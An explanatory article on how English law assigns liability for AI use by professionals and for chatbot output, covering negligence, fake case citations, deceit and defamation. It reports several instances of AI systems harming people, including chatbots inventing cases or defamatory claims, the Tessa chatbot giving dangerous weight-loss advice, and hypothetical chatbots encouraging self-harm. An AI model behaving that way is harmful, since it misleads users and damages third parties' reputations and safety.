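Professionals generally owe their clients reasonable skill and care, so a client has to show that a competent member of the profession would have acted differently. A radiologist, solicitor or surveyor who relies on AI is not strictly liable for its mistakes. The taskforce treats AI as another professional tool, so a professional can breach the duty by using it or by not using it.

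### What counts as reasonable skill and care

The usual test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave John Bolam electric shock treatment without a drug to relax his muscles, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors always used the drug, while others thought it carried risks of its own. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if others would not, and Bolam lost the case.

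The test protects honest disagreement within a profession, but not every opinion an expert will defend. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a judge can reject a professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. The taskforce's draft took the same approach, according to Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*.

Common practice isn't always a defence either. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), solicitors in Hong Kong gave a client's money to another solicitor in return for his promise to send the property documents, and he disappeared with it. Nearly every firm in Hong Kong completed purchases this way, but the Privy Council still found the solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. In Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, Caroline Hearn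 likewise says that following a widespread market practice on AI won't necessarily protect professionals.

The standard of care also changes over time and varies by profession. The judge in *Bolam* remarked that a surgeon couldn't justify operating as people did in the eighteenth century by saying he didn't believe in anaesthetics. Clyde & Co quotes the taskforce as saying that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A GP who uses an app to look at a mole therefore has to meet the standard of a competent GP on that date, and a dermatologist using the same app may have to meet a higher one.

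### Careless uses of AI

The taskforce gives several examples of how a professional might breach this duty, the simplest of which is choosing an unsuitable tool. If the developer of the mole app tested it only on pale skin, a doctor who relies on it to reassure a Black patient has probably been careless, even if the app works well on other people.

She might have learned about the problem through due diligence, which the taskforce considers particularly important when a system is new or its provider is untested. An accountant who buys a tax program from a start-up should at least ask how the company updates it after a Budget. If he doesn't ask, and the program uses out-of-date rates for 200 clients, he will struggle to blame the start-up.

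Professionals must also understand the AI they use well enough to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how it works, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. A financial adviser who doesn't realise that her pension tool ignores inflation may tell a client that he can afford to retire at 60 when he can't.

Testing takes place before a professional relies on a tool, and oversight takes place afterwards. A property solicitor could try a lease-reading tool on 50 old leases whose contents she already knows, and find that it misses handwritten amendments. She may be negligent if she skips this test. If she runs it but then approves 300 summaries without opening a lease, the taskforce thinks a court is "likely" to find her negligent. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026) allows one exception, for output that nobody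 can check independently but that a professional could reasonably trust, though it reports no known legal AI of this kind.

A solicitor is "highly likely" to be in breach if they put confidential information into an insecure system, for example by pasting a client's secret takeover plan into a free chatbot. The client may still struggle to prove a loss because, as Gatehouse Chambers points out, the information will probably sit on a server where nobody with access cares about it. But if hackers get into the server and the target's share price jumps before the bid, the loss could run into millions.

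Finally, a professional may be in breach by not telling a client that they used AI. A company that pays a tax partner £5,000 for her opinion and receives a chatbot's answer under her name has good reason to complain. But if the answer was right, the company has suffered little or no loss. Telling the client is not by itself a defence for bad work, as the law firm Cripps warns in *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI*.

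### Lawyers who cited cases that don't exist

English judges have already dealt with one kind of careless AI use many times. The leading decision is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases.

In the first, a homeless man wanted a council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that didn't exist and misstated the law. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, the man's legal team dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

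The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court concluded that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. But the judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board and referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

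The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. Court staff checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases didn't exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The claimant had done the research himself, using AI among other sources, and his solicitor had copied it without checking. The court accepted that the solicitor hadn't known the cases were invented, but referred him to his regulator.

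The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research. A lawyer can be in contempt only if they know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness alone isn't contempt. But a lawyer who files fake citations should normally expect to be referred to a regulator, and public criticism by a judge will rarely be enough.

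The warning didn't work very well. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), immigration judges reported a considerable increase in citations of fictitious cases in the second half of 2025. In one appeal, an adviser had cited a non-existent Court of Appeal decision, *Horleston*, possibly after clicking on Google's AI search by accident. When the judges tried the search themselves, it listed different judges who had supposedly decided the case each time they reworded the question.

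Lawyers who bring a judicial review claim in the Upper Tribunal must now sign a statement that each case they cite exists, can be found from its citation and supports their point. The tribunal also said that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citation through is likely to be more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check his own work. In the second of the two cases it considered, it referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator.

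The tribunal's remarks on confidentiality are less reliable. It called ChatGPT "open-source" and said that uploading a document to it places the document in the public domain. ChatGPT isn't open-source, and uploading a document sends it to OpenAI's servers without publishing it. A solicitor still has no right to share a client's confidential information without suitable protection, but a judge in a negligence claim would need to know what the provider did with that information.

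The tribunal thought specialist legal AI was of "enormous benefit" in the hands of trained professionals. The output of these tools still needs checking. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) tested leading American research products on more than 200 legal questions and found false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of them. Those tests date from 2024, and the tools have improved greatly since. But lawyers still fail to check AI output. In 2026 a judge criticised a firm in *Cork v Smith* for relying on an insolvency rule that didn't exist, and Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* describes the referral of two more solicitors and their firm.

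### Why a disciplined lawyer may owe the client nothing

None of these orders compensated a client. The £2,000 payments went to the council, and a regulator's main job is to protect the public by deciding whether a lawyer should keep practising. A client who wants damages has to sue and prove a loss.

The homeless man probably suffered no loss, because the council had already housed him by the time the judge considered the fake cases. Other clients will suffer losses. In another 2025 case, the High Court struck out the appeal of a former solicitor who was representing himself and had cited 25 non-existent cases. If a lawyer's fake citations got a client's case struck out, and the client had a 40% chance of winning £100,000, the client could claim about £40,000 from the lawyer. Courts compensate people for the lost chance of winning a lawsuit, although in *Gregg v Scott* they refused to compensate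 a patient for a lost chance of recovery.

The opposite can also happen. If a solicitor checks nearly everything but misses one AI error in a contract, her regulator may take no interest, even if her insurer pays the client £300,000.

### Professional rules as evidence

A client suing a barrister over fake citations would have little difficulty proving carelessness. As early as January 2024, the Bar Council's guidance said that misleading the court with AI output would be "grossly negligent" even if inadvertent. It would be hard to find a responsible body of barristers who thought otherwise.

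Surveyors have much more detailed rules. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors brought into force on 9 March 2026. It applies where AI has a material impact on a surveyor's service. Before buying such a system, a firm must ask the supplier in writing about its training data and known risks of bias, among other things. A named surveyor must take responsibility for a written decision on whether the output is reliable. If there is too much output to check individually, the firm must examine random samples. The firm must also tell clients in advance when and why it will use AI, and it can't upload confidential data without written consent from the people affected.

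These requirements closely resemble the taskforce's list of breaches, perhaps partly because Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, was also in the working group for the surveyors' standard.

The institution expects judges to take its standards into account, and CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* predicts that this one will provide clear benchmarks for negligence claims, but the standard won't decide those claims by itself. Suppose a surveyor uses AI to value a house at £460,000 for a mortgage lender when it is worth £400,000. If he kept no record of why he trusted the figure, the lender's lawyers will use that as evidence of carelessness. But the standard also requires his firm to ask about the AI system's environmental impact, and a failure to do that would have been unrelated to the lender's loss.

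Courts also allow valuers a margin of error, often about 5% for an ordinary house. If the AI had produced a figure of £415,000, the surveyor would probably owe nothing even if he had broken every rule in the standard, though he could still face discipline.

### The radiologist who doesn't use AI

The taskforce's most disputed claim about professionals is that they may be negligent for *not* using AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos had been making this argument for some time. In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) told professional negligence barristers that widely recognised practices would surely come to include AI in every profession. He also questioned how anyone would decide that a tool with 99% accuracy was good enough for a careful professional but one with 95% was not.

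The taskforce gives three examples of professionals who could be liable for not using or recommending AI, according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*. A radiologist doesn't use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among a huge number of similar transactions. A solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents.

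The auditor's case shows why the argument is attractive. If 200 of a company's 2 million payments are fraudulent, an auditor who checks 100 at random has only about a 1% chance of finding one. AI can check every payment, but so can ordinary software with fixed rules. A claimant would therefore have to show that a competent auditor would have chosen AI over both ordinary software and checking by hand.

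The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers called the radiologist example in the draft "overly simplistic". It argued that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, and that a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines and bodies such as the medical royal colleges have recommended it. This objection deserves attention because a lower threshold would help the association's clients.

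The cases also support it. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient lost the use of his arm after a blood transfusion during an operation. An article in *The Lancet* had warned of the danger six months earlier, but the anaesthetist hadn't read it. The Court of Appeal held that he wasn't negligent. Lord Justice Denning thought doctors couldn't be expected to read every article, though he accepted that a new recommendation might become so well proved and well known that they should adopt it.

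A&O Shearman raises a different objection, that professionals should be free to choose between tools that can do a job properly. It answers that the radiologist is likely to be liable only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome.

The taskforce's test answers most of both objections. According to Legal Futures, a court would ask whether a competent colleague of similar seniority and specialism should have used AI for the task. The answer depends on expert evidence and any guidance from professional bodies. A radiologist who did not use an AI tool will normally have a defence under *Bolam* if they can call respected colleagues to testify that they also work without it. The same rule protects a reasonable choice between two tools.

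The association and the taskforce still disagree on one point because of the words "(if any)". The association treats guidelines as a condition of liability, whereas the taskforce treats them as evidence, so on the taskforce's view a claimant might win without them. An American court reached a similar result in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a gale. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. An English judge could likewise find the profession's reasons for avoiding a tool illogical, but judges rarely do so in medical cases.

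The example also leaves out who buys the tool. A radiologist can't use a system that her hospital hasn't bought, so a claim that she should have used one would be about the hospital's spending. Judges are reluctant to tell an NHS trust that it should have bought software instead of hiring nurses. The claim against the radiologist is much stronger if the tool is already on her screen and she switches it off.

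### How much AI improves accuracy

Breast screening has some of the best evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the normal practice. In the other, AI estimated the risk, marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

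Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore reported in *The Lancet* how many cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not give a larger share of healthy women a false alarm.

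Eisemann and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial.

This is the large-scale research the association asked for, at least for breast screening. It supports a hospital that adopts AI, but a hospital that relies on two radiologists doesn't yet look negligent. In February 2025 the British government announced a trial involving nearly 700,000 women to test how well AI works in NHS breast screening. While the NHS is still testing AI, it is difficult to argue that every competent radiologist must use it.

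The evidence also varies between tasks. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, said that AI for spotting suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research. In January 2025 it allowed, but did not require, urgent-care departments to use four AI tools for finding fractures while they collected further evidence.

Even a patient who proved that her radiologists should have used AI could lose on causation. The Swedish radiologists missed about 26% of cancers without AI and about 20% with it. On those figures, AI would have caught only about a quarter of the cancers they missed, assuming they still caught all the others. That isn't enough to satisfy the but-for test, so she would need to have AI tested on her own mammogram.

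AI can also make a professional less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital can't assume that a human in charge of the tool will catch its mistakes, and a radiologist may have a sensible reason to distrust it.

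The solicitor in the taskforce's third example has a weaker defence. Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared manual document review with review by people using software that learns from their decisions. On average over five tests, the software-assisted teams found 77% of the relevant documents, and the manual reviewers found 59%. Of the documents the assisted teams selected, 85% were relevant, compared with 32% for the manual reviewers. An English court approved such software in 2016, in a case with more than 3 million documents. On the disclosure form in the Business and Property Courts, parties are now asked to explain a decision not to use it, particularly when they have more than 50,000 documents to review.

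More recently, Vals AI's *Legal AI Report* (2025) compared commercial generative AI products with lawyers working without AI. The best product scored 95% on answering questions about documents, against 70% for the lawyers, but the lawyers did better on marking up changes to contracts, by 80% to 65%. The products have improved a good deal since, so the contract result may already be out of date.

A client would also find it easier than a patient to prove a loss. If lawyers read 400,000 documents at 50 an hour and charge £100 an hour, the review costs £800,000. If AI would have done it equally well for £60,000, the client has lost £740,000, and nobody has to guess what the AI would have found. In the taskforce's example, the solicitor only has to advise the client to consider AI, so a client who heard the advice and preferred manual review would have no complaint. Hearn expects many of these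 arguments to end before they reach a judge, because clients will refuse to pay for the slower method.

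## Who answers for what a chatbot says

A solicitor who relies on AI normally reads the result before her client does, but nobody at an airline or a bank reads its chatbot's answers before customers do. If an answer is false, the customer can seek compensation under English law in three ways.

| | Negligent misstatement | Deceit | Defamation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who claims | Someone who relied on the statement | Someone who relied on the statement | The person or business it describes |
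| What the defendant did wrong | Took too little care over its accuracy | Knew it was false, or didn't care whether it was true | Published it, however carefully |
| What the claimant suffered | A loss from relying on it | A loss from relying on it | Serious harm to reputation |

### When the words are the company's own

Negligent misstatement is useful to claimants because it covers purely financial loss, which negligence usually excludes. It comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information in a relationship like the one between the bank and the agency can assume responsibility for it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given the reference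 "without responsibility".

A claimant suing over a chatbot's statement must first show that the statement is attributable to a person or business. The AI system has no legal personality, so the statement can't legally be its own, and Enyo Law notes that no English authority settles whether AI can speak "on behalf" of a person. The taskforce expects courts to attribute a chatbot's words to a business that presents it as communicating with the business's authority, or that represents, even by implication, that the chatbot's answers are correct. A business can also adopt a statement afterwards, for instance if an employee reads the transcript and tells the customer that the statement is correct.

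Suppose a saver asks a building society's chatbot whether she can take £40,000 out of a two-year account early without a penalty. The chatbot, which carries the building society's name, says yes. She withdraws the money and is charged £900. She has probably never heard of the company that built the chatbot, and that company may know nothing about the account. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks neither the application developer nor the foundation model developer is likely to have made a statement to her. That seems right, because she was relying on the building society to know its own charges. If the software was at fault, the building society can try to recover its loss under its contract with the supplier.

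A developer that runs a chatbot under its own name can't point to another business in this way. It will argue instead that it passed on AI-generated output it had no knowledge of or belief about. Slaughter and May reports that someone who does only that probably isn't responsible for the output's accuracy. But the developer may still make implied representations about how it built and tested the tool. If it advertises that its chatbot gets 99% of tax questions right when its own tests showed 80%, people made that false statement, so the usual rules apply.

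### The bereavement fare

The best-known case on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

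Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity when it was only part of the website. Nor did the tribunal see why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between the two sets of fares, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The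 ticket prices in the decision actually add up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to a slip in the arithmetic.)

The decision doesn't bind English courts, and it is weaker support for a claimant than its fame suggests. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The airline didn't produce the contract terms it relied on or any information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been a scripted program and not AI in the taskforce's sense. When a scripted program gives a wrong answer, somebody has usually typed that answer in, so a court can easily find carelessness.

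An English court might examine the airline's conduct more closely. Slaughter and May reports that the taskforce sees the negligence in careless decisions about design, testing and deployment that permitted the false output, not in the output itself. If an airline had tested its chatbot on 2,000 questions about refunds without finding a mistake, it could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

A customer like Moffatt would have a better claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies when one party to a contract misled the other into making it. The company has to pay unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it up to the time of the contract. An airline would struggle to prove that about a chatbot's answer, because nobody there had seen the answer and the staff who knew the refund policy believed the opposite. Someone who buys a ticket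 after a false answer is therefore in a much stronger position than someone who only asked for information.

Hausfeld reports that a German appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm, also treated inaccurate answers from a chatbot on a company's website as the company's own, not as those of an independent third party.

### What a warning can do

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise organisations to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI, that it may be wrong and that its views aren't the organisation's. A clear warning makes it less likely that the organisation has adopted the chatbot's answers, and less reasonable for a customer to rely on them.

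A two-word disclaimer protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, but since the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 a business's disclaimer of responsibility for negligence has generally had to be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a building society failed to check whether the chimneys still had support, and they later fell through the roof. The House of Lords didn't let him rely on his disclaimer against the buyer, partly because she had paid for the valuation and people buying cheap houses could seldom afford a second one. Consumers now have similar protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

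An airline would have trouble calling it reasonable to close its telephone line, send passengers to a chatbot and tell them in small grey type not to rely on its answers. It would do better to have the chatbot decline questions about refunds and give passengers the number of someone who can answer them.

### Deceit when nobody saw the sentence

Deceit requires a dishonest human. The defendant must have made a false statement without believing it, and must have intended the claimant to act on it. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tram company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. That right depended on official consent, which the directors honestly expected but didn't get. The House of Lords held that they weren't liable, because a false statement isn't fraud if the person making it honestly believes it, even carelessly.

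Nobody at a company has any belief about a sentence that its chatbot composes without human review, so the taskforce looks at what people decided beforehand. In a passage that Freshfields quotes, it accepts that deceit is possible if the company that built or deployed the chatbot meant it to give the false answer, or was reckless about whether the answer was true, and also wanted somebody to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, no human needs to have reviewed the particular sentence, but humans must have been sufficiently involved in the chatbot's parameters, objectives or deployment.

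Suppose a car dealer instructs his chatbot to tell every customer, falsely, that the car has had one owner. He intends the lie each time the chatbot tells it, even if he never reads a conversation. If he instructs the chatbot only to be helpful, and it invents a service history once, he has not deceived anyone. A harder case between these two is one where thirty buyers have complained about invented service histories and the dealer keeps the chatbot running because sales are up.

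A dealer who knows that his chatbot sometimes makes things up looks reckless, but almost everyone who deploys a chatbot knows this, so it is difficult to say when doing so is reckless. If that knowledge were enough for fraud, almost every false answer would be fraudulent. A dealer can honestly believe that the next answer will be right if he knows that one in 500 is wrong, but not if he knows that half are.

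Fraud is also harder to prove against a large company, where knowledge may be split among employees. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, and an estate agent who didn't know made false statements to the buyers. The Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statements to establish fraud. Similarly, an engineer may know that a chatbot invents warranty terms, while the sales manager who puts it in front of customers doesn't. Unless the claimant can find one person who knew both things, or didn't care, she will probably have to sue in negligence instead.

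Claimants still have good reasons to plead deceit. A defendant can't exclude liability for its own fraud or have the damages reduced because the claimant was careless, and it must pay for all the loss that flows directly from the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Deceit can cover non-deliberate harm, the subject of the legal statement, because the defendant need only intend the claimant to act on the false statement. A dealer who lies to sell a car is therefore liable even if he thinks the buyer will love it.

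### From two kinds of publisher to one test

A chatbot can also harm someone who never used it. Suppose one tells a builder's customers that he went to prison for fraud. To win a defamation claim, he must show that the statement referred to him, reached someone else, and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. If he trades through a company and the company sues, it must show serious financial loss. Neither has to prove carelessness, and a defendant who says the statement was true must prove it. Because liability is strict, who counts as a publisher matters a great deal.

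In the January draft, the taskforce divided publishers into primary ones, who create defamatory material, and secondary ones, who pass on what others have created. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce asked whether the creator of an autonomous AI system was a primary publisher of its output or, more likely, a secondary one with protection under statute. The division works well for a newspaper and a newsagent but badly for a chatbot, because neither the developer nor anyone else wrote the chatbot's words, so there may be no primary publisher.

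The test in the final text is whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication, which avoids that puzzle. The taskforce calls the answer "highly fact-specific" but says liability is more likely if somebody manually reviewed the output before publication, or if a business deliberately used AI to publish statements to the public. A sports website that fills its pages with AI-written match reports is a clear example of the second case.

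Enyo Law puts the first point more strongly, saying that anyone who manually reviews the output before publication will be liable as an editor. This seems to penalise the checking that the taskforce expects of professionals. The sports website has only a weak incentive to skip the review, since it is probably a publisher whether or not anybody reads the reports, and an editor might catch the libel. The incentive is stronger for a company running a general-purpose chatbot, where publication is in real doubt.

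The test may reach further up the supply chain than the taskforce's views on negligence suggest. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that a foundation model developer that only licensed its model might still be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. This idea has a basis in *Byrne v Deane* (1937), where somebody put up a rude verse on a golf club's wall. The Court of Appeal thought the club's owners had taken part in publishing the verse by leaving it there, although the claim failed because the verse wasn't defamatory. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the same court considered it arguable that Google became a publisher of comments on its blogging service once it had received a complaint and had time to act.

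However, a chatbot's statement about the builder is harder to remove than a verse on a wall, because the chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks about him. The developer could block his name, but that would also stop the chatbot from recommending him to people who want an extension built.

### Defences that depend on belief

Whittaker reports that several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a defendant who relies on the public interest defence must show that it reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. The defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. If the text was never read, nobody had a belief about publishing it or held the opinion in it.

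The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) makes a similar point but includes truth among the defences that are unlikely to succeed. Truth fails as a defence to an invented conviction only because the statement is false. The defence doesn't depend on anyone's belief, so a website whose AI correctly reports that the builder went to prison has a complete defence even if no human knew it.

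The taskforce accepts that the defences for intermediaries are also hard to apply. Under section 5 of the 2013 Act, a website operator has a defence if it shows that it didn't post the statement, and in some cases it must contact the person who did. With a chatbot's answer, there is no such person. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects someone who took reasonable care and wasn't the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher. A developer might argue that it was none of these, but the defence is based on the assumption that somebody else was, and a judge may be reluctant to leave the builder with nobody to sue.

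### The first claims

No English court appears to have decided a defamation claim over AI output. In November 2025, the UK Human Rights Blog reported no known judgment anywhere in the UK. At the time, the Belfast libel lawyer Paul Tweed was reportedly preparing a group action against companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon. The claimants would argue that AI output is new material, and so falls outside the protection for websites that host other people's words. In July 2026, Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, still expected that the courts would have to decide who publishes an AI-generated statement.

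The nearest English case is about privacy rather than defamation. In June 2026 the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court over sexualised images of her that its chatbot Grok had generated. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she relies on data protection law and the misuse of private information, and has asked for an order to stop Grok from generating such images. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI?* says her lawyers also want to hold xAI to account for the way it designed the chatbot. The taskforce excluded data protection from its statement, so the first important English judgment on a chatbot's output may depend on law that the statement doesn't cover.

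Claimants have done better in Germany, where a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google in May 2026 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked German publishing businesses to scams carried out by unrelated companies with similar names. A search on 10 February still gave a similar answer after the businesses had sent Google a formal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

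Google said it was only a search engine showing third parties' content. Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026) explains that the court held the summaries to be Google's own statements, because the AI had made a connection that none of the underlying pages made. Keystone Law's *Defamatory AI summaries* (2026) reports that the court thought Google could reasonably check each summary automatically against the pages it linked to. This is a first-instance decision, and Google may appeal.

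An English judge would start from different cases. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a training company sued Google over a search result that quoted a forum post calling its course a scam. The High Court held that Google wasn't a publisher of the words, because software had selected them without human input. A claimant could distinguish that case for the reason the Munich court gave, since the 2009 result repeated text from a website, while an AI summary may contain a statement that appears on no website.

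German and English law also differ on how to treat people who read only the headline. The Munich court compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which German publishers can be liable even if the article corrects them. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the *News of the World* had printed pictures from a computer game that put the faces of two soap actors on pornographic images. The article explained that the actors were victims. The House of Lords rejected their claim because a judge must consider the article as a whole, even if many readers look only at the headline and pictures. Google could cite *Charleston* if the summary itself contained a prominent correction, but the case would help it less if the correction were on another page that few people open.

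The one clear American result came in May 2025, when a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI in a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about guns, and it falsely linked Walters to embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen several warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. It also held that Walters hadn't proved fault and had no recoverable damages. Tedone thinks a claimant would also struggle in England if the only reader didn't believe the statement, because it would have caused no serious harm.

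In another American case that is still going, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault. Google argued that the chatbot hadn't legally published anything and that no identifiable audience had relied on it, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. A Delaware judge let the case proceed on 24 July 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she left the novel questions for later, so the ruling gives little indication of whether Starbuck will win. He dropped an earlier case against Meta.

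A claim by LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company, looks more like one that could succeed in England. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts after a Google tool made a false statement about the company, which is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026. Cancelled contracts are good evidence of serious financial loss. A builder whose potential customers never call has a harder case to prove. If he asks the chatbot about himself, only he sees the answer, so it isn't published to anyone else. He will need the developer's logs to find out what the chatbot told other people.

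### Harm without a false fact

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers asked the taskforce to address harm from conversations with AI, such as when a support chatbot encourages someone to hurt herself. The final statement appears not to cover this subject, which is absent from both 5RB's list of what the statement addresses and Whittaker's summary of its scope.

The law on false statements is poorly suited to these cases. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave users advice on losing weight. The advice might have been accurate for most adults, but it was dangerous for someone with anorexia. IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'* (2026) describes a claim in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's faith-based medical advice delayed urgent treatment he needed, and a judge can't decide whether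 a statement like the one in that headline is true.

Ordinary negligence is a better fit, because self-harm is a physical injury and the rule on economic loss doesn't apply. A charity or NHS trust that invites people in distress to talk to its chatbot has probably assumed responsibility for them. The position of a company offering a general-purpose chatbot is less clear. Much may depend on the distinction in *Tindall* between making a danger worse and failing to protect someone from it. A chatbot that encourages a user to hurt herself makes the danger worse, while one that fails to notice how ill she is seems closer to failing to protect her, as the police in *Tindall* did when they left ice on the road.

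The company would also argue that the user's own decision was an intervening act. Two House of Lords cases weaken that argument. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2000), a man the police knew was a suicide risk killed himself in a cell. The police were liable because they had a duty to guard against exactly that act, though the court halved the damages. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory accident left a worker with severe depression, and he took his own life almost six years later. His employer was liable for his death.

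Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The claimant or her family must show that she probably wouldn't have harmed herself without the chatbot's encouragement, and she may already have been very ill. But the family may, unusually, have a complete record of the conversation.

A claimant who suffers no physical injury needs a recognised psychiatric illness, because negligence doesn't compensate distress alone. The Law Commission's product liability proposals include a new framework for psychiatric harm, but they are a long way from becoming law. An older tort, from *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), covers people who deliberately cause severe distress. In that case, a practical joker told a woman that her husband had broken both his legs. The Supreme Court held in *O v Rhodes* (2015) that recklessness isn't enough for this tort, so a company that carelessly releases a chatbot that produces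 cruel messages would not be liable under it.

Even parents with a strong claim over a teenager's death may recover very little. They usually did not rely on the child's income, and the main payment to them is a bereavement award, fixed by law at £15,120 in 2020. A dispute with a developer over how its model behaves could cost many times that, so few solicitors would take the case on a no win, no fee basis.
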